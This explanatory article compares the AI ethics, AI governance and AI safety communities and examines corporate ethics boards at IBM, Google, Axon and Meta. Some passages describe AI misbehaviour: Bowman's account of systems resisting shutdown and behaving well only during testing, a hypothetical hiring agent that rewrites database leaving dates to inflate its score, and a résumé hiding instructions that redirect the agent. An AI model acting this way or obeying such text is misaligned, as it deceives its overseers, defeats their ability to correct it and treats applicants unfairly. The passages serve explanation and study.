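# AI ethics, AI governance and AI safety: three communities, their remedies and their overlap

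## What AI ethics, AI governance and AI safety each mean

AI ethics, AI governance and AI safety refer to three bodies of work on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI), and to the people who do that work. AI ethics deals mainly with fairness, accountability, transparency, rights and the damage AI systems do in everyday use. AI governance means making and enforcing rules for AI, inside organisations and by states. AI safety aims to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, including harm on a catastrophic scale. Many people treat the three as separate communities, each with its own conferences, funders, vocabulary and co-authors.

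An outsider can easily miss the difference between AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts the example of Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at the AI company OpenAI. That November, Aaronson told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other", but admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing.

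### AI ethics

In the broad sense, AI ethics is the effort to have people design and use AI systems ethically, a definition that excludes almost nothing. In practice, people use the term more narrowly. AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, an explainer from the safety side, associates the term with present-day harms: algorithms biased against marginalised groups, poor treatment of the crowd workers who help train AI, environmental costs, and artists losing their livelihoods to generative systems.

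The field took shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began using algorithms and the harms became apparent. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces the field's roots to older research on technology and society. High-level principles came out of this period, and two conferences dating from 2018 gained prominence, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

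The papers published there give a fair idea of the field's priorities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the complete proceedings of both conferences up to July 2025, 1,775 papers, with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and lack of recourse (having no way to contest an automated decision) appeared almost only in the ethics papers. So did certain remedies, such as involving affected people in a system's design or checking fairness for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

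The label "AI ethics" covers people with little training in common. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, separates "ethics and AI" from "ethics in AI". A philosopher doing ethics and AI compares what a system does with commitments that society already holds, such as privacy or human rights, and can do this without examining the system's inner workings. An engineer doing ethics in AI changes the training data, the learning procedure or the measures of success until the outputs meet some ethical standard. Ratti also describes a third kind, the "ethics of AI", and thinks that some familiar complaints about AI ethics come from judging one kind of work by the goals of another.

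### AI safety

AI safety can be defined broadly or narrowly. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, which they call the Safety Conception. It holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, work on bias, privacy and misinformation counts as safety research.

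Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many safety researchers would agree with that definition if asked, but would still talk as though the field were about catastrophic risks from future systems. For example, in a September 2022 guide for newcomers on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, the researcher Sam Bowman describes AI safety as the project of ensuring that future progress in AI does not end civilisation. He adds that the term is "extremely vague".

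Bowman's argument for the narrow sense starts from the possibility that future systems will reason and plan far better than people do. In such a system, almost any simple goal becomes dangerous if pursued far enough, because avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources both help to reach it. Bowman's example is a machine computing pi to ever higher precision, which would eventually need the sun's whole energy output. A system could understand what people value and still have no reason to act on it. It could also behave well during testing because it was not yet in a position to succeed. The field's central problem is therefore alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what human values require. In 2022, Bowman reported a consensus within the field that these risks could become concrete within about 4 to 25 years, with a better than 10% chance of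 global catastrophe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini know that their definition departs from this usage, but they defend it on practical grounds. The boundary of a field affects who reads whom, who gets funding and whom politicians consult as experts, so they would rather have people judge every effort to reduce AI harm on its merits. This is a reasonable argument about how to set priorities, but it is less useful for identifying a community, because the wide definition makes nearly everyone at FAccT a safety researcher and few of them would describe themselves that way.

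Policymakers also use "safety" to mean different things. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill on advanced models. Both contain claims about what makes a system safe, but a model could satisfy either one and fail the other. The article calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to share without agreeing on what it means.

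*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the AI safety community to the early 2000s and to people who combined effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions) and concern about existential risk (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Bo and colleagues also trace it to safety engineering and to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on superhuman AI.

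AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect safety papers partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because so much of the work comes out as preprints and blog posts. The field's distinctive subjects include catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that someone plants in a model) and errors on inputs unlike the training data. Among its distinctive methods is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a model performs internally.

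### AI governance

Governance is the odd one out, because people disagree about whether it names a community at all.

*AI Ethics vs. AI Governance*, from the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), distinguishes the "shoulds" of ethics from the "hows" of governance. Ethics covers the moral principles for developing and using AI, while governance covers the structures, processes and controls by which an organisation applies them. For example, one ethical principle is that a system should treat people fairly whatever their protected characteristics. Governance puts that principle into practice by auditing for bias at regular intervals, setting requirements for training data, tracking outcomes by demographic group, and documenting what happens when an audit finds a problem.

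On this account, governance is a function, so it can't be a rival to ethics, just as a building inspector can't be a rival to the building code. The article also promotes IEEE's own standards and certification scheme, which belong on the "how" side, so the association has an interest in the idea that principles need ways to put them into practice. Still, the distinction is useful inside a company. It is less useful for questions such as whether governments should restrict the most capable models, where people dispute the "should" and the "how" together.

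Writers in AI safety also see governance as a function, but they tie it to safety. According to AISafety.info, governance aims to prevent disastrous outcomes, as technical safety work does, but it uses institutions and norms to stop misuse, spread good safety practice and keep dangerously misaligned systems out of use. Bowman calls long-term AI governance "arguably a subset" of safety work, though one that requires very different skills and close contact with government officials.

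Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concern about inadequate governance in both the ethics and safety literatures, but the two differ on what governance is for. Ethics papers mainly treat it as a way to assign liability and keep someone accountable, while safety papers focus more on technical robustness and reliability over a system's life. Some researchers work primarily on governance itself. When Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers for their primary area, 25 chose governance, though the survey limited them to four options.

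### The three side by side

Most of the entries in the table below come from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, Bo and colleagues, Bowman, and the IEEE Standards Association. The governance column is the least precise because many people who work in governance do not publish research.

| | AI ethics | AI governance | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms put first | Discrimination, loss of privacy, decisions without explanation or recourse, harm to workers and the environment | Harm that nobody is responsible for preventing or correcting; misuse; unsafe deployment; weak coordination between countries | Accidents, misuse, systems that pursue the wrong goal, loss of control, catastrophe |
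| Parent disciplines | Philosophy, social science, human rights, studies of technology and society | Law, political science, economics, international relations | Computer science, safety engineering, philosophical work on existential risk |
| Main venues | FAccT, AIES | Government departments, standards bodies, company committees, research centres such as the Centre for the Governance of AI | Alignment Forum, preprints, laboratory websites, invitation-only events |
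| Typical remedies | Bias testing, explanations, routes of appeal, participation by affected people | Laws, standards, audits, named responsibilities, incident procedures | Alignment training, interpretability, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), monitoring |

Some of the entries are more similar than they look. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, pair transparency in ethics with interpretability in safety, since both respond to opaque systems. They pair accountability with scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. In their view, safety researchers still frame alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers frame it as one of justice. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current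 AI*, describes the same gap in vocabulary, with utility functions, agents and incentives on one side and fairness and accountability on the other. Its author doubts that the difference matters much when people recommend policy.

### A hiring system, seen three ways

The IEEE Standards Association illustrates its distinction with a hiring algorithm that screens thousands of résumés in minutes. Suppose an employer trains such a system on its recruiters' past decisions. In one month 300 men and 200 women apply, and the system selects 90 of the men (30%) and 30 of the women (15%) for interviews.

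Someone from AI ethics would call this possible discrimination, and would ask whether the model repeats old bias, whether rejected applicants can find out why, and who is responsible for an unfair result. Whether the model appears biased depends on the measure used. Suppose the recruiters would have picked the same 120 people if they had read all 500 résumés themselves. The system then makes no mistakes when compared with the recruiters, but men still pass at twice the rate of women. Which measure matters depends on whether the recruiters were fair to begin with, and the system's output can't settle that. Ratti recalls a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants, in which the news organisation ProPublica and the tool's maker disagreed about which notion of fairness to use. For the employer, the ethics proposals would include testing by group, an explanation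 with each rejection, a way to appeal, and a say for applicants in how the system works.

A governance specialist would look at the same two percentages and ask who was supposed to notice them. Perhaps nobody owns the system, nobody keeps records, and the last person to check it has left the company. The specialist would then propose a named owner, an audit trail, regular bias audits, and a written procedure for handling any gap an audit finds. A specialist who works for a government may propose a law. The IEEE Standards Association lists risk assessments, documentation and human oversight among the requirements of the European Union's AI Act.

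Many safety researchers would have little interest in the screener, because it only sorts documents and a person does the rest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count the bias as a safety problem, but a researcher with a more technical agenda might only test whether the system fails on résumés unlike those in its training data, such as one listing an unfamiliar foreign degree.

Then the employer replaces the screener with an agent, a system that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. It advertises the post, writes to candidates, interviews them by chat, rejects most of them and makes offers. Its developers train it to fill posts quickly with people who stay at least ninety days.

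The safety researcher would now object that the score leaves out much of what the employer wants. An agent trained on it might learn to favour applicants with no other options, because they seldom leave. Researchers call this reward misspecification. If the agent can write to the personnel database, it might change the leaving dates and so tamper with the signal meant to correct it. The researcher would propose testing the agent in a closed environment, red-teaming it, training it on human judgements of its conduct, and monitoring the reasoning it writes out as it works. The employer could also simply withhold write access to the database.

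Another risk is that an applicant could hide text in a résumé instructing the agent to offer an interview. Under the definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), this is a security problem, because safety concerns unintended harm where nobody is attacking the system. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that adversarial attacks are a common topic in the safety literature, so the boundary between safety and security is no firmer than the one between safety and ethics.

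The agent also changes the work of the other two communities. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics papers about agents tend to be about the effects on people who deal with them, while safety papers tend to be about agents acting alone or with other agents. An ethics researcher would worry about the applicant who spends an hour arguing with a machine and then has nobody to appeal to. A governance specialist would want limits on what the agent may promise, logs of what it did, and a person accountable for any offer it makes.

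All three communities might well ask for a human to approve each hire, but for different reasons, and one approval step may not serve them all. If a recruiter clicks through two hundred decisions in a morning, the company has someone to blame, but the rejected applicant gets no real hearing and the agent gets hardly any supervision.

### From near-term and long-term to three labels

In the late 2010s, writers describing the division mostly sorted people by whether they focused on near-term or long-term AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists", who thought attention should go to existing and near-term systems, and "futurists", who thought it should go to the possibility of radically transformative AI.

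Baum traces the futurist side back to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. When the early predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to see talk of human-level machines as bad for their reputations. Deep learning and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* then revived the argument. In a 2016 newspaper article, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called the warnings about superhuman machines a distraction from the discrimination that people were already building into algorithms.

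These factions do not correspond exactly to ethics and safety. Baum's presentists included engineers who thought social effects were somebody else's job, and the futurists included people who simply wanted to build a general intelligence. Baum therefore proposed dividing people instead into "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake. Baum also notes an irony in the principle that all lives count equally, which leads some people to fight racial bias now and others to put that fight second, on the grounds that future people vastly outnumber the living.

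Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described "two seemingly separate communities", one focused on issues such as privacy and algorithmic bias and the other on less certain risks such as broad superhuman capabilities. They thought it was a mistake to see these concerns as disconnected, because the research directions and policies people choose now could shape what happens much later. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, wrote of an "alleged" gulf and borrowed from law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons.

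In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) gave the most careful criticism of dividing AI issues into near-term and long-term. They found that writers conflated four distinctions: how advanced the AI system is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be. Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another. For example, if today's algorithms entrench an injustice that lasts for generations, the technology is near-term but the impact is long-term, so the problem doesn't fit neatly into either category.

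Prunkl and Whittlestone compared research groups by plotting the capability of the AI systems each group studied against how soon the effects would occur. The AI Now Institute studied the immediate effects of present systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI worked mostly on long-term effects, but of systems across the whole range of capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone's own research was mainly on the medium-to-long-term effects of near-to-medium-term systems, which they thought others had neglected.

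They also showed how the two-camp picture led to bad arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's case did not depend on its coming soon. The real disagreement was over how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

That criticism has held up. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both literatures now study whether the goals of AI agents match human preferences, so "long-term" has become a poor name for much safety research. Polemical writing still uses the word, though. An essay in Public Seminar (2024) calls longtermism a form of "ethics washing", a way for companies to look responsible while avoiding problems that bear on their current business.

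Others divide the field differently. *Approaches to Understanding AI*, a talk at a 2019 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, named ethics, fairness and safety as the dominant approaches. It listed fairness separately, though most people now treat it as part of ethics, and did not include governance. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security, also describes three groups, but as factions competing for influence, among them people concerned about far-future risks and people alarmed by the chatbots and deepfake generators already in use. Bo and colleagues sorted their respondents by method, into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers, because "ethics" and "safety" left some people out. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, locates the disagreement in theories of knowledge, between functionalists, who evaluate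 a model as an isolated predictor, and constructivists, who consider the society around it.

The split into ethics, governance and safety differs from all of these. It is common but has no founding text. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention in passing that one could separate research on ethics from technical approaches and from governance and policy, but they use a different scheme. They also call the whole field "AI ethics and society", including work on superintelligence, so in 2020 "ethics" could still refer to the whole field. Bowman's 2022 guide comes closest to stating the split explicitly, with separate headings for AI safety, AI ethics and long-term AI governance, but it also has headings for effective altruism, longtermism, the rationalist subculture and optimism about artificial general intelligence.

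## IBM's ethics board and company self-review

IBM has had a board to review its own AI work since 2019. The labels "ethics", "governance" and "safety" all fit the board to some degree. It was called the AI Ethics Board for at least its first five years. Most of its work is governance as the IEEE Standards Association uses the term, because it turns principles into procedures and makes particular people responsible for them. IBM's current principles also include "human value alignment", an idea closely tied to AI safety.

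Other large technology companies have similar groups, and all of them are in an awkward position because they review products their employer wants to sell. It is useful to know whether such a board has ever stopped or changed something the company would otherwise have done. There is some evidence that IBM's board has, but not much.

### How a case moves through the company

IBM (2024) describes the procedure in *Reflecting on the Five-Year Anniversary of IBM's AI Ethics Board*. The company reviews "use cases", which are particular applications of a technology. Using face-matching software to unlock phones for a client would be one use case, and using it to search a crowd would be another.

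A proposed use case goes first to an AI Ethics Focal Point, an employee in the business unit with an official role in ethics. The focal point looks for ethical problems, tries to reduce the risks, and forwards the project to the board if it needs further review.

The assessment covers the type of data that went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for a harmful purpose that nobody planned. The reviewers then set guardrails, or conditions on how the project may proceed. IBM doesn't list them, but a case at Microsoft gives examples. According to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story based on interviews with company ethics chiefs, Microsoft had built software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. The software could help people with impaired speech, but it could also produce political deepfakes.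 An internal panel debated it for more than two years before allowing a full release in February 2021, on the conditions that someone verify the speaker's consent and that a team trained in company policy approve purchases.

At IBM, the harder cases go to the ethics board. In 2021 it consisted of about 20 department leaders. Its co-chairs were Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, and Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board. IBM does not explain how the board votes or whether the committee can overrule it.

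Suppose a client asked IBM for the hiring agent described in the previous section. A focal point who asked about data would soon consider whether the recruiters' past decisions were biased. Asking who will use the system, and where, would lead them to the employer's legal duties. But the agent might also alter the leaving dates in the personnel database to improve its own score. A reviewer could ask every question IBM mentions without thinking of this, because nobody would be misusing the system.

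IBM does have a longer checklist, the AI Risk Atlas, which grew out of a paper by the board and covers more than 60 risks of machine learning and generative AI. A questionnaire identifies the risks that apply to a given project. IBM also sells this questionnaire as part of watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI systems, and describes the product as a "prime example" of the board's work feeding back into the business.

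*3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021) describes other support for the review process within the company, including a volunteer "advocacy network" and a design method called "ethics by design", which every business unit has to adopt. IBM's researchers have also released free toolkits. One, AI Fairness 360, contains 70 measures of fairness and 10 algorithms for reducing bias, while another helps developers defend models against adversarial attacks. The first toolkit belongs to ethics and the second to safety, in the terms of the previous section. IBM runs all of this through an expanded version of its existing privacy programme, which may help explain why a privacy officer co-chaired the board.

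### From "ethics" to "responsible technology"

Rossi joined IBM in 2015 as its global leader for AI ethics and brought together 40 colleagues to work on it. The group published a paper, *Learning to trust AI systems*, in which IBM committed to several steps, including setting up an internal ethics board. In 2016 IBM helped found the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, and in 2018 it published its Principles for Trust and Transparency. IBM dates the board's mandate to 2019, but Reuters says the board was created in 2018, possibly because it counted from an earlier, less formal stage.

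IBM's AI Ethics Board is now called the Responsible Technology Board. IBM has not announced a date for the change, but it probably came between March 2025 and February 2026. The five-year report of November 2024 uses the old name throughout, as does *KI-Agenten* (Hagemann and Oosterbosch, 2025), the German edition of an IBM paper on AI agents dated March 2025. By February 2026, an IBM web article referred to the "AI Ethics Board, now named the IBM Responsible Technology Board".

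IBM gives no reason for it either. The board's work may have outgrown AI, as IBM now describes its remit as "AI and emerging technologies like quantum computing". However, the board was already looking beyond AI in 2021, when Montgomery told Reuters that it had begun discussing implants and wearables that connect computers to brains. IBM had also already used the phrase "responsible technology" as a section heading in its 2023 report on environmental, social and governance matters, and the office that produced the board's five-year report is called the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

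The company may also have wanted to stop using the word "ethics". Rossi's title has changed in the same way, and The Female Quotient's speaker profile, *Francesca Rossi*, gives it as Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance. Well before this, Baram (2021) reported in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* that Rossi disliked the term "ethical A.I." because she thought ethics belonged to the people and institutions around a technology. The new name suits that view, but nothing IBM has published connects the two. Montgomery has since left, and Rossi's co-chair is now Betsy Greytok.

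IBM has also revised its principles. In 2021 and 2024 it had five "pillars" of trustworthy AI: fairness, explainability, robustness, transparency and privacy. It now has four, because explainability has become part of transparency. Fairness has become "Fairness and Human Value Alignment", under which IBM wants systems to operate fairly and behave in line with relevant human values, for example by not producing hateful text or carrying out harmful actions. The robustness pillar now mentions "unpredictable behavior of other AI systems".

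The mention of harmful actions probably reflects the spread of AI agents, which can take actions as well as generate text. Rossi also researches value alignment, so the idea had an advocate on the board. But IBM's examples all concern products in use, so IBM means something more modest by "alignment" than Bowman does.

### Facial recognition and the board's part in it

The board's best-documented decision came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a client asked IBM to customise facial recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that the board declined, concluding that manual checks would be good enough and would intrude less on privacy because no photographs would be kept in an AI database.

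In June 2020, as protests over the police killing of George Floyd spread across the United States, IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna told members of Congress in a letter that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (IBM, 2020). IBM also opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

Contemporary reports credit the withdrawal to people outside the company. The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020) quotes a person familiar with the matter, who attributed the decision to more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates. That criticism drew on Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ made more mistakes on women and people of colour than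 on white men. Rivero (2020), in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*, gives the study a similar role. A financial analyst said facial recognition was a sliver of IBM's business, so the withdrawal probably cost the company little.

The board may still have been involved in the withdrawal, since it had recently turned down a facial recognition project. Reuters places that refusal six months before the withdrawal, but this cannot be right if Reuters means the June letter, because the project concerned COVID-19, which was not publicly known in December 2019. The stronger evidence against the board's involvement is that IBM's five-year report on it does not mention facial recognition, although a company celebrating its ethics board would have good reason to credit it with such a well-known decision.

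The scope of IBM's withdrawal from "general purpose" facial recognition depended on what the company meant by that phrase. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, wrote to IBM on 25 June 2020 with fifteen questions, including how it defined the phrase, which contracts it would end, and whether the policy applied outside the United States. IBM's chief privacy officer sent a one-page reply two weeks later. According to EDRi's *IBM's facial recognition*, the reply answered none of the questions, and EDRi concluded that public relations had motivated the withdrawal.

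Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office in 2023 for a national biometrics platform. The first stage covers fingerprints. Later stages add facial matching for immigration officials and then for the police, who could compare one person's photograph with a database of images. In September 2020, IBM had described this "one-to-many" matching as the type of facial recognition most likely to lead to mass surveillance and racial profiling.

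IBM denied breaking its promise. A spokesman said that the platform was not general-purpose, that it helped officials identify suspects, and that it could not take in video, which searching a crowd would normally require. A technology researcher at Amnesty International replied that no use of one-to-many matching was compatible with human rights law. IBM's argument is consistent with the exact words of the 2020 letter, but many people who read it at the time would have expected the company to stay out of such work. TechSpot noticed that the original announcement, a post by Krishna, had disappeared from IBM's website, apparently in early 2022.

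A police database of faces seems like a hard case that a focal point should send to the board. Wilding does not mention the board, and IBM's spokesman did not cite any board review in defence of the contract.

### Whose account it is

Nearly everything known about the board's procedure comes from IBM. Baram's article relies on an interview with Rossi. Green and Lim wrote about IBM for a World Economic Forum project in partnership with Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The diagrams in their article came from IBM, which also takes part in several of the Forum's AI initiatives. The Notre Dame Tech Ethics Lab, itself a partnership with IBM, called Green and Lim's longer case study "independent". The Reuters story comes closest to outside reporting on the board's decisions, but it depends on what the companies' ethics chiefs were willing to disclose.

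This affects what the accounts include, though it doesn't mean they are false. IBM reports it had trained more than 600 suppliers in technology ethics by the end of 2023, towards a target of 1,000, but gives no figure for the use cases its board has reviewed, changed or refused. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the pandemic case was typical or simply the best example available.

### Google's council and Axon's board

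Two boards of outside experts failed in public, so more is known about what went wrong with them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) mentions both.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019. Its eight members were supposed to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Two of the appointments were controversial, and Google employees, some under the name Googlers Against Transphobia, petitioned for the two appointees' removal. One member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it, before it could review anything.

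Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board that worked for three years. The board had eleven members and published two annual reports. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, so a member who attended the usual two meetings received $15,000 a year. A separate organisation, the Policing Project, provided staff and drafted the reports.

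In June 2022, without first consulting the board, Axon announced plans to develop Taser-equipped drones for schools. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which effectively ended it. Later that year Axon replaced it with the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products with attention to racial equity.

Google chose members whom many of its staff would not accept. Axon's members seem to have been acceptable enough, but the company could ignore them on the decision that mattered most. Resigning was their strongest response, and they could do it only once. Employees on an internal board like IBM's have even less freedom to protest, because resigning in public could end their careers at the company.

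### Choices in designing a board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier treat these failures as design problems. They identify five choices a company has to make: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it has.

"How to design an AI ethics board" considers such boards for a different purpose from that of IBM, Google or Axon. It examines how a board could reduce harm to large numbers of people, especially threats to life and physical safety, including unlikely events with extreme consequences. The dangers it mentions include new biochemical weapons and AI systems that seek power or deceive their operators. It is less concerned with lawsuits or damage to a company's reputation. Schuett and Carlier, who co-wrote it, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the paper comes largely from governance researchers, who apply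 a remedy associated with AI ethics to the aims of AI safety.

An ethics board could advise the company's directors, oversee the release of models and research, support risk assessments, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues think the release of a model is one of the most important moments to intervene. A board might recommend a staged release, in which the company publishes a smaller model first and watches for misuse, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2. Or it might recommend giving users access only through a controlled interface, so the company can check who they are and cut them off.

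Unlike the approach of Schuett and colleagues, IBM's procedure reviews one application at a time. This works well when a client has a definite purpose in mind, but less well for a general model that thousands of strangers will adapt, because nobody can list the uses in advance. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that companies might keep powerful models behind an interface instead of publishing them, while the report on IBM's board declares that "open is safe".

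**Legal form.** An internal board consists of employees. It can get information easily and understands how the company works, but managers can disband it whenever they like, and it cannot legally enforce its decisions. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract, which makes it more independent and allows its decisions to bind the company, but few companies will agree to this. The main example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds and manages a company, and that company hires the board's members. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions. Even in this arrangement, a company that ignores a ruling faces at most liability for breach of contract.

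Most ethics boards have 10 to 20 members. Larger boards can handle more cases but find it harder to agree. The first appointments matter most, as Google discovered, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should make them. They also think a company should not be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions.

A board's decision rules can change the outcome of a vote. Suppose 12 members of a 20-person board attend a meeting. If a decision needs a majority of all members, it takes 11 votes, so a proposal to block a product fails even if 10 people support it and only 2 oppose it. If it needs a majority of those present, 7 votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that demanding rules can bias a board towards inaction. A deadlock stops a product that needs the board's approval, but lets through one that the board has to vote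 to stop. It also matters who can call a meeting, because a board that meets only at the company's request can't respond to an emergency.

A board needs money, information and sometimes outside experts. A company that funds its board directly gains leverage over it, so Meta funds its trust several years in advance. Information is harder to arrange, because managers may leave out bad news or bury it in long documents. Schuett and colleagues recommend checking what managers supply against other sources, such as internal auditors and trusted employees. IBM's focal points are useful sources because they see projects early. But they belong to the business units whose projects they assess, so a focal point who raises too many objections may make trouble for colleagues.

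The table compares four boards on these points. The details of IBM's come from Reuters and IBM, and the rest from Schuett and colleagues.

| | IBM's board | Google's external council | Axon's first board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 20 department leaders (2021) | 8 outside experts | 11 outside experts | 22 people, hired through a separate company |
| Subject | Uses of AI and other new technology | Google's work on advanced technology | AI in policing products | Posts on Facebook and Instagram |
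| Power | Can refuse projects; senior leaders oversee it | Advice only | Advice only | Binding decisions on content |
| Resources | Focal points in each business unit | Four planned meetings a year | Two meetings a year; outside staff support | Budget of $20 million a year |
| Outcome | Still operating, under a new name | Closed after a week | Nine members resigned in 2022 | Operating in 2023 |

Schuett and colleagues describe an ethics board as one more layer of defence, which mostly supports or duplicates work that other parts of a company already do. The board could make things worse if other teams relied on it and checked their own work less carefully.

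At the time, the developers of the most capable models did not have boards with binding power over releases. Microsoft's Aether Committee advised the company's leaders. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) had an internal review committee that played a key part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but the committee's influence depended on the company's willingness to listen. Meta's Oversight Board could overrule the company's decisions about posts but had no say over its AI models.

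### The charge of ethics washing

Critics often describe company ethics boards as "ethics washing". The researcher Ben Wagner used the term about Google's council in Times Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019), a news story published as the council collapsed. He meant a superficial effort that a company uses for some other purpose, "like avoiding regulation". The term thus combines a claim about whether the board does anything with a claim about why the company has it.

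On the first point, Google's council fits the description best, because the company publicized it and it never did any work. But Google also had internal committees that did a good deal. In 2020, a financial firm asked Google's cloud business to help it decide whom to lend money to. Google thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. It then ruled out all similar deals until researchers found better ways to deal with the bias. Another Google panel held back new services for reading emotions from faces.

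These decisions had a real cost, so it is hard to dismiss the committees as a show. The public knew almost nothing about the decisions until Reuters reported them. Google's effective committees worked in private while its public council did nothing, which suggests that publicity is a poor guide to whether a board has any power.

Axon's board is harder to classify. Its members took the work seriously enough to resign in protest, and their reports were public. But Axon treated ethics as optional when it consulted the board on ordinary products and left it out of a plan to put armed drones in schools. IBM's board falls somewhere in between. It has a procedure, trained staff and at least one known refusal, which is more than a board kept only for show would need. But it has no public record of decisions, and the Home Office contract shows how far IBM could go while still claiming to honour its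 commitments.

The second claim, about motive, is harder to test, and companies do not hide that their motives are mixed. Rossi told Baram that firms may want to act on their values, contribute to social justice, or protect their reputations, and that ethical AI can be a competitive advantage. A board can properly serve a company's interests as well as the public's, but problems arise when those interests diverge or money is short. Fortune (2023) reported that AI ethics teams were among the first to be cut when technology companies reduced costs. Twitter cut its ethical AI team days before the first big round of layoffs under Elon Musk. Google denied a report of cuts to its own teams and said that it was still investing in them.

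Rights campaigners told Reuters that companies should not make decisions with such broad consequences on their own. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said that ethics committees could be the best solution if they became truly transparent and independent, but did not think this was realistic. Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, argued that a company that gives up profit for the sake of society has to answer to its shareholders and loses business to its competitors, and wanted laws that would apply to all companies equally.

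The companies in the Reuters story said they would welcome clear rules, provided the rules were flexible. That does not fit the simplest version of Wagner's charge, that companies use ethics to avoid regulation altogether. But a board can still help a company influence the rules. IBM's five-year report lists policy among the board's main areas of work, and in it one member says that the board "educates lawmakers on AI regulation". In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) presented IBM's views to a Senate subcommittee and introduced herself as both the company's chief privacy and trust officer and co-chair of its AI Ethics Board.

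## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design

IEEE, a professional engineering body with more than 420,000 members, intended *Ethically Aligned Design* as guidance for everyone who builds AI. It published three versions between 2016 and 2019. The final edition has eleven chapters, on subjects ranging from classical ethics to liability law.

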